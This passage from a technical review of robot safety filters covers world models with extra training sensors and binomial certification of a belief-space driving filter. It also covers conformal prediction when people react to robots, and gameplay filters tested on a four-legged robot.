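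Sometimes extra sensors are needed only during training. In another experiment, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A filter that used an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Kim and colleagues trained a world model to predict thermal images as well as ordinary ones, while giving it only ordinary images as input. The filter that used this model lifted the pan every time. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier than a filter with a thermal camera did, and at less consistent temperatures.

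A world model learns to predict, and what is easy to predict may not be what matters for safety. A latent state that never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites earlier results showing that an encoder trained to predict its own next latent state can discard every unstable part of the system's motion. The paper compares three ways to supply the missing information: training a classifier on a finished world model, adding safety labels to the world model's training, and adding a separate encoder alongside the world model that learns only from the labels. The first can't recover information that the latent state has already lost.

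None of these latent-space experiments includes another person or vehicle that reacts to the robot. A driver's intention is like the contents of the bottle in that a camera can't see it directly, but a driver can also act to hide it. In principle, a latent disturbance could represent this by choosing an outcome that leaves the robot's memory ambiguous, but only if the world model has learned from its training data to distinguish the possible intentions.

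A trajectory predictor is easier to check than a world model with a latent disturbance set. The predictor's modes have no names, but each corresponds to a path on the road and a range of accelerations and steering angles. An engineer can therefore compare a recorded driver's action with these ranges to see whether the inference hypothesis held. To check a latent disturbance set, the engineer has to encode the recording with the world model's own encoder. If the encoder discards the relevant information, the check can pass even though the robot is in danger.

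## Certifying a trained safety filter and deploying it

The belief-space guarantee requires an exact value function and a true inference hypothesis, and a trained filter may have neither. Its network can assign a positive value to a state from which a collision is unavoidable, and the 18-dimensional road example has no grid solution to check the network against. The opponent can also act outside the inferred control bound. But a developer can run the finished filter many times in simulation and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on its failure rate.

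### Counting failures in simulation

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, developed such a test for trained value functions:

1. Choose a level $\delta$ and keep only the states where $V\ge\delta$. A higher level gives a smaller region and leaves more room for the network's errors.
2. Draw $N$ starting states independently from that region.
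3. Simulate the robot from each one and count the number of failures, $k$.
4. Find the smallest failure rate $\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \beta.$$

If the true failure rate is $\epsilon$, then $\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}$ is the probability that a particular set of $i$ runs fails and the rest succeed. There are $\binom{N}{i}$ such sets, so the sum is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. If this probability is at most $\beta$, so few failures would be very unlikely at that rate, and the developer can state with confidence $1-\beta$ that the true rate is no higher than $\epsilon$.

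$\epsilon$ limits how often the filter fails, while $\beta$ is the risk that the developer drew an unusually lucky sample. Greatly reducing $\beta$ takes relatively few extra runs. If no run fails, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 runs with $\beta=0.05$ and 1,146 with $\beta=0.00001$.

This is the usual exact confidence bound for a proportion. Lin and Bansal derive it both from conformal prediction and from scenario optimization, which replaces an uncertain constraint with many sampled ones. They prove that the conformal prediction method reduces to scenario optimization.

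An earlier version of Lin and Bansal's method could certify only regions in which no sampled run failed. Permitting some failures makes the test much less sensitive to a few bad states. In an example with three vehicles avoiding one another, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified region by about 45%. The simulated outcomes can also improve the network. For a rocket landing between no-go zones, no region met a 99.99% safety requirement until they retrained the value function on simulated results.

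These examples have no opponent or disturbance, so one simulation is enough to determine whether the policy is safe from a given state. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Testing the belief-space filter

Hu applied the test to the belief-space filter in the road example. Each starting state includes a belief as well as positions and speeds, and each simulation runs the robot's learner along with the filter. The person follows one fixed policy, trained to cause failures, and each run lasts 10 s.

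With $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.00001$, 438 of 20,000 runs failed, an observed failure rate of 2.19%. The inequality gives $\epsilon=2.66\%$, so the certified safety level is 97.34%. Raising $\delta$ to 0.7 increases the certified level to 98.7%, but the robot then has to reject starting states it could have handled.

Most of the failures came from the 475 runs in which the person acted outside the inferred control bound at some point. Of those runs, 338 (71%) ended in failure, compared with 100 (0.5%) of the other 19,525. Some of this difference may arise because the person, as the opponent, was trying to cause failures and so may have left the bound mainly when that helped. Still, a developer who could recognise these runs in advance would avoid most of the failures without shrinking the safe set everywhere.

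### The trusted inference region

Hu does this with a score $h(z)$, which is non-negative when the robot expects its inference to be reliable from the joint state $z$. The trusted inference region is

$$\Omega_{\delta\mid h}=\{z:\ V(z)\ge\delta\ \text{ and }\ h(z)\ge 0\}.$$

In the road example, $h$ is a classifier. Hu simulated a million random starting states, labelled each by whether the person's actions stayed within the bound for the whole run, and trained the classifier to predict the label from the starting state. On 200,000 other states, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. A trajectory predictor's confidence score could serve the same purpose.

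The joint inference-safety test draws its starting states from this region and otherwise repeats the direct test. It counts every failure, whether or not the inference was correct, so the certificate doesn't depend on the classifier being accurate. The developer only has to freeze the classifier before drawing the test sample.

| | Direct test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
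| Failures after incorrect inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures despite correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| All failures | 438 | 107 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Failures despite correct inference fell from 100 to 6, which is surprising because the classifier had learned to predict only inference errors. Perhaps failures with and without inference errors start from similar states, such as those where the person is already close to the car. If so, the classifier is partly detecting dangerous situations in general.

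Hu compares the joint test with raising $\delta$ until the direct test certifies the same safety level. The joint test is much more permissive by that comparison, since it rejects few starting states beyond those the classifier rejects. But the proof would hold for any region chosen in advance, including one from a classifier trained to predict collisions directly. Comparing it with such a classifier would show how much of the benefit comes from modelling inference.

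The method also depends on a reasonably good learner. If inference failed in a third of all situations, the robot would have to reject a large part of the safe set or accept a weak certificate.

### Rejecting and falling back

Deployment adds one check to the ordinary filter:

1. At the start of an encounter, the robot computes its joint state and checks whether it lies in the trusted inference region.
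2. If it does, the robot runs the belief-space filter for the certified period, with $\delta$ instead of zero as the lowest value the filter accepts.
3. If it doesn't, the robot either rejects the situation or falls back. Rejecting means not using the filter, which in assisted driving means handing control to the human driver. Falling back means switching to a more conservative filter that is certified for that state.

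A person the classifier rejects is still in front of the car, so the overall risk depends on what happens next. If the classifier rejects 4.67% of the states in the direct test, Hu's figures imply that the filter fails in roughly 36% of the rejected states, which would account for the difference between 438 and 107 failures. The fallback reduces the overall risk only if it fails less often than that in the same states.

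If the fallback is the filter that uses only physical states, and it fails on the rejected states in 22.3% of runs, its rate in the earlier trials, the overall failure rate would be about $0.51\%+1.04\%=1.55\%$, compared with 2.19% without the classifier. The rejected states are probably harder than average, so the real benefit could be smaller or disappear. A developer can check this by running the binomial test on the fallback, with starting states drawn only from the rejected region. A human driver used as the fallback is harder to test, and may have only a second or two to take over.

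### What the certificate covers

The 99.21% figure is an average over starting states drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Real streets may produce a different mix. If some situations are up to ten times as common there as in the sample, the failure rate could rise as much as tenfold, to 7.9%. The figure also covers only a single 10 s encounter. If the true failure rate were 0.79%, a car would have about a 55% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent encounters.

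The certificate also holds for only one opponent. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy can meet a safety limit against the opponents it trained with and exceed it against a new one, because the opponent's strategy affects which situations arise. The 2023 experiments suggest that this effect can be large. Hu and colleagues' belief-space car failed 5.7% of the time when the adversary stayed within the inferred control bound and 36.4% when it did not. The trials began from random states, some outside the learned safe set, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the certified levels, but they do show that a developer can't assume a certificate against one adversary will hold for another.

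For longer encounters, Hu suggests repeating the region check during the run. The repeated checks are a sensible warning system, but the certificate doesn't strictly apply to them, because it is based on states sampled from a distribution the developer chose, and the states reached during a run depend on what the robot and the person have done. An opponent that keeps the car's belief near 0.5 while approaching will produce many states that were rare in the original sample. A developer could address this by simulating many complete runs, picking one recheck time at random from each, and certifying the filter on the states at those times.

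Another difficulty is that when a recheck fails, the fallback has to take over in the middle of an encounter, perhaps too late to avoid a collision. Hu mentions a stricter test that would help, which counts a run as a failure if the robot leaves the safe set at any point. A robot that passes this test is less likely to be about to crash when the 10 s end.

Repeated testing can also weaken the confidence level. If the result isn't good enough, Hu suggests increasing $\delta$, $\epsilon$ or $N$ and running the test again. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so after 100 attempts the chance of a wrong certificate could be 0.1% instead of 0.001%. Dividing $\beta$ by the planned number of attempts corrects for this and requires few extra runs.

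Hu's 2026 paper reports safe rates of 94.3% for the belief-space filter and 77.7% for the physical one. These match the 2023 failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3%, so they almost certainly describe the same trials and are not independent confirmation. The reported completion rates of 99.8% and 37.6% also match the 2023 results to within 0.1 percentage points, but only if every trial that didn't time out counts as complete, including those that ended in failure. If only trials that finished safely count, the rates fall to 94.1% and 15.4%.

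### When the filter changes how people behave

Conformal prediction works only if later encounters resemble the calibration data, and a robot can change those encounters by acting on the result. For example, a car that has always kept well away from pedestrians may learn from its recordings that they rarely leave their predicted paths. If it then drives closer, pedestrians may step aside or hesitate, and the recordings would no longer describe how they behave.

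Hu assumes that the agents' actions don't change the distribution. This assumption is mild within the simulation, because the runs already use the finished filter against an opponent that reacts to it. It becomes a problem when the developer changes the filter after calibration, uses recordings made with a different policy, or deploys the car among people who react differently from the simulated ones. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) presents a related method with a similar weakness. According to the paper, performance will suffer if conditions differ from the offline data, and its robot narrowly missed a 99% safety target because the network that sets its safety margin is imperfect.

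Recalibrating a car's safety margin can leave it too small if people deviate more from their predicted paths when the car comes closer. Suppose the car stays outside a circle of radius $r$ around each predicted position, and 90% of people deviate from the prediction by at most $1.25-0.25r$ metres. At $r=2$ m, this bound is 0.75 m, so the car reduces its radius to 0.75 m. The bound then rises to 1.06 m, and the new radius covers fewer than 90% of people. Recalibrating again gives a radius of 1.06 m, then 0.98 m, and the radius gradually settles at 1 m. If people reacted more than four times as strongly, the swings would grow instead.

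### Recalibrating until nothing changes

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses this kind of repetition. The robot drives with its current radius, collects new interactions, recalculates the radius and adjusts it part of the way towards the new value. The process stops when the radius barely changes. At that point the data match the policy, so the conformal guarantee applies again.

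The procedure provably converges if the product of two sensitivities is below one. The first is how much the calibrated radius changes when people's behavior shifts, and the second is how much their behavior shifts when the radius changes. The proof covers only the final policy. The procedure starts with no safety margin, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a road.

They tested the method with small simulated vehicles that had to cross paths within 30 s. Each cell gives the percentages of collisions, successful runs, and positions outside the predicted region, in that order. The last figure should be at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

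| Method | Two vehicles | Three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No safety margin | 43.0 / 57.0 / – | 35.2 / 24.5 / – |
| Calibrate once | 0.0 / 90.5 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 88.5 / 40.4 |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 0.5 / 96.5 / 12.4 | 1.0 / 87.5 / 11.0 |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 1.5 / 97.0 / 4.1 | 0.0 / 97.0 / 7.1 |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, where it led to deadlocks, and far too optimistic with three. A developer therefore can't correct for the shift by always adjusting the margin in the same direction. With repeated recalibration, the error rate stayed close to its target in both cases, although it slightly exceeded the 10% limit with three vehicles.

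All three vehicles were adjusting their margins in that experiment. When Binny and Dixit ran the version without retraining for more rounds, the regions began to change again. The procedure had stopped at an unstable point, so a radius that has stopped changing may change again.

### Allowing for the shift in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee after every update. Their method uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which adds an allowance for the largest change that could occur in the data. Let $r_j$ be the radius in round $j$ and $q_j$ the radius that the data from that round support. The next radius must satisfy

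$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much people's deviations can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. If $\kappa$ is below one and the data support a smaller radius, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In the illustrative example, $\kappa=0.25$, $r_0=2$ m and $q_0=0.75$ m. The formula gives 1 m, exactly the radius needed to cover 90% of people once they have reacted. If people reacted less strongly, the radius would be larger than necessary for a few rounds and then shrink further.

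The method needs a starting radius that is already known to be safe. It also uses a higher percentile of the deviations than the target requires, to allow for an unlucky sample. With 1,000 runs, a 90% target and 95% confidence, it uses the 939th smallest deviation instead of the 900th. The 95% confidence applies to each round separately. The bound on the chance of at least one unlucky calibration grows by five percentage points per round, so after 20 rounds it reaches 100% and the method no longer guarantees anything about all the rounds together.

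In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m while coverage stayed at the 90% target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds before recovering. When they calibrated only once, the radius was about 0.54 m and coverage also collapsed.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds, and the drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. But no method had any collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid each other, so the test shows a gain in efficiency more than in safety. The simulation also used $\kappa=0.6$, although the proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ below one third.

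The hardest part is finding $\kappa$. The theoretical formula multiplies worst-case sensitivities over every time step, so the result quickly becomes very large. For the simulated pedestrian, even if the car never comes closer than 0.8 m, the formula gives a possible shift of about 190 m in the person's path over 5 s when the car's planned velocity changes by 1 m/s. The simulated person's reaction to the car can't exceed 1 m/s, so the real shift is at most 10 m. A practical value has to be estimated from data, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow, and the guarantee then depends on the estimate being high enough.

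The formula also requires people to respond smoothly. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not, since a slightly slower car can make them go instead of wait, which shifts their path by several metres.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the same idea to teams of robots. Because errors within a team are related, the method calculates one score for each mission and type of robot instead of treating every robot as a separate sample. A designer can require, for example, that at least four of five robots track a target accurately throughout a mission. The guarantee covers each update, whereas methods like Binny and Dixit's provide one only after convergence.

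Hu names both 2025 methods as possible extensions of the belief-space certificate. Adapting the second would be simple in principle. If a change to the filter could lower a run's smallest failure margin by at most $M$, the developer would count every run with a margin below $M$ as a failure. But finding a useful $M$ would be difficult. The inferred control bound jumps when a type's probability crosses the threshold, and a switching filter can change abruptly from driving to braking, so a small change to either could cause a large change in the encounter.

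### Simulating the worst case before each action

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual check of the value function with a simulation that the robot runs while operating. When the task policy proposes an action, the robot simulates taking it and then following its safety policy while a trained adversary tries to make it fail. It accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state in which it can remain safe, such as a stable stance, without failing on the way.

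This check avoids relying on the critic's numerical estimate, which may have the wrong sign, but it is only as good as the simulator and the trained adversary. If the robot loses the match, at least one attack defeats its safety policy in the simulator, but even if it wins, a stronger adversary might have beaten it.

Checking every possible disturbance would remove that doubt. The version of Hsu and colleagues' ISAACS filter that did so had no failures, but it intervened about five times as often as a filter based on the exact safe set. A gameplay filter simulates only one trajectory, which makes it less cautious and fast enough for a robot with 36 state variables. If the simulation takes several control steps to compute, the robot makes a new decision only once per simulation.

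Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on a four-legged robot that had trained with forces of up to 50 N. In one test a person tugged at the robot while it walked, and in the other it crossed uneven ground that it had not trained on.

| Filter | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Uneven ground: runs without a fall | Mean time to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 |
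| Value function | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 |

The gameplay filter did best on safety, but the robot took two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground as it did without a filter. The tests are small, and a person can't tug the robot in exactly the same way for each method. Even ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 26% at 95% confidence.

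Another simulation showed why the match has to end in a stable state. With that requirement, the robot stayed safe however short the match was, although shorter matches made the filter less efficient. When the robot only had to avoid failing before the match ended, short matches led to more failures than using no filter, because a robot that is about to fall can easily reach the end of a short match before it does.

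A gameplay filter has no certificate of its own, but a developer can apply the same binomial test to it. The test takes more computation because each run contains many matches. If a run has 100 steps and the filter simulates a 100-step match at each one, the test needs about 100 times as many simulated steps as it would without the matches.

Nguyen and colleagues' simulated matches don't include a belief about another agent. Adding one would require running the robot's learner at every simulated step, which is fast for Bayes' rule but slower for a large trajectory predictor. The simulated opponent could then act outside the inferred control bound, so the check could catch some dangers that the belief-space value function misses. But if the opponent could always use any type's actions, the filter would be about as cautious as a robust policy, so the designer would still have to decide how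 far to trust the robot's inference.
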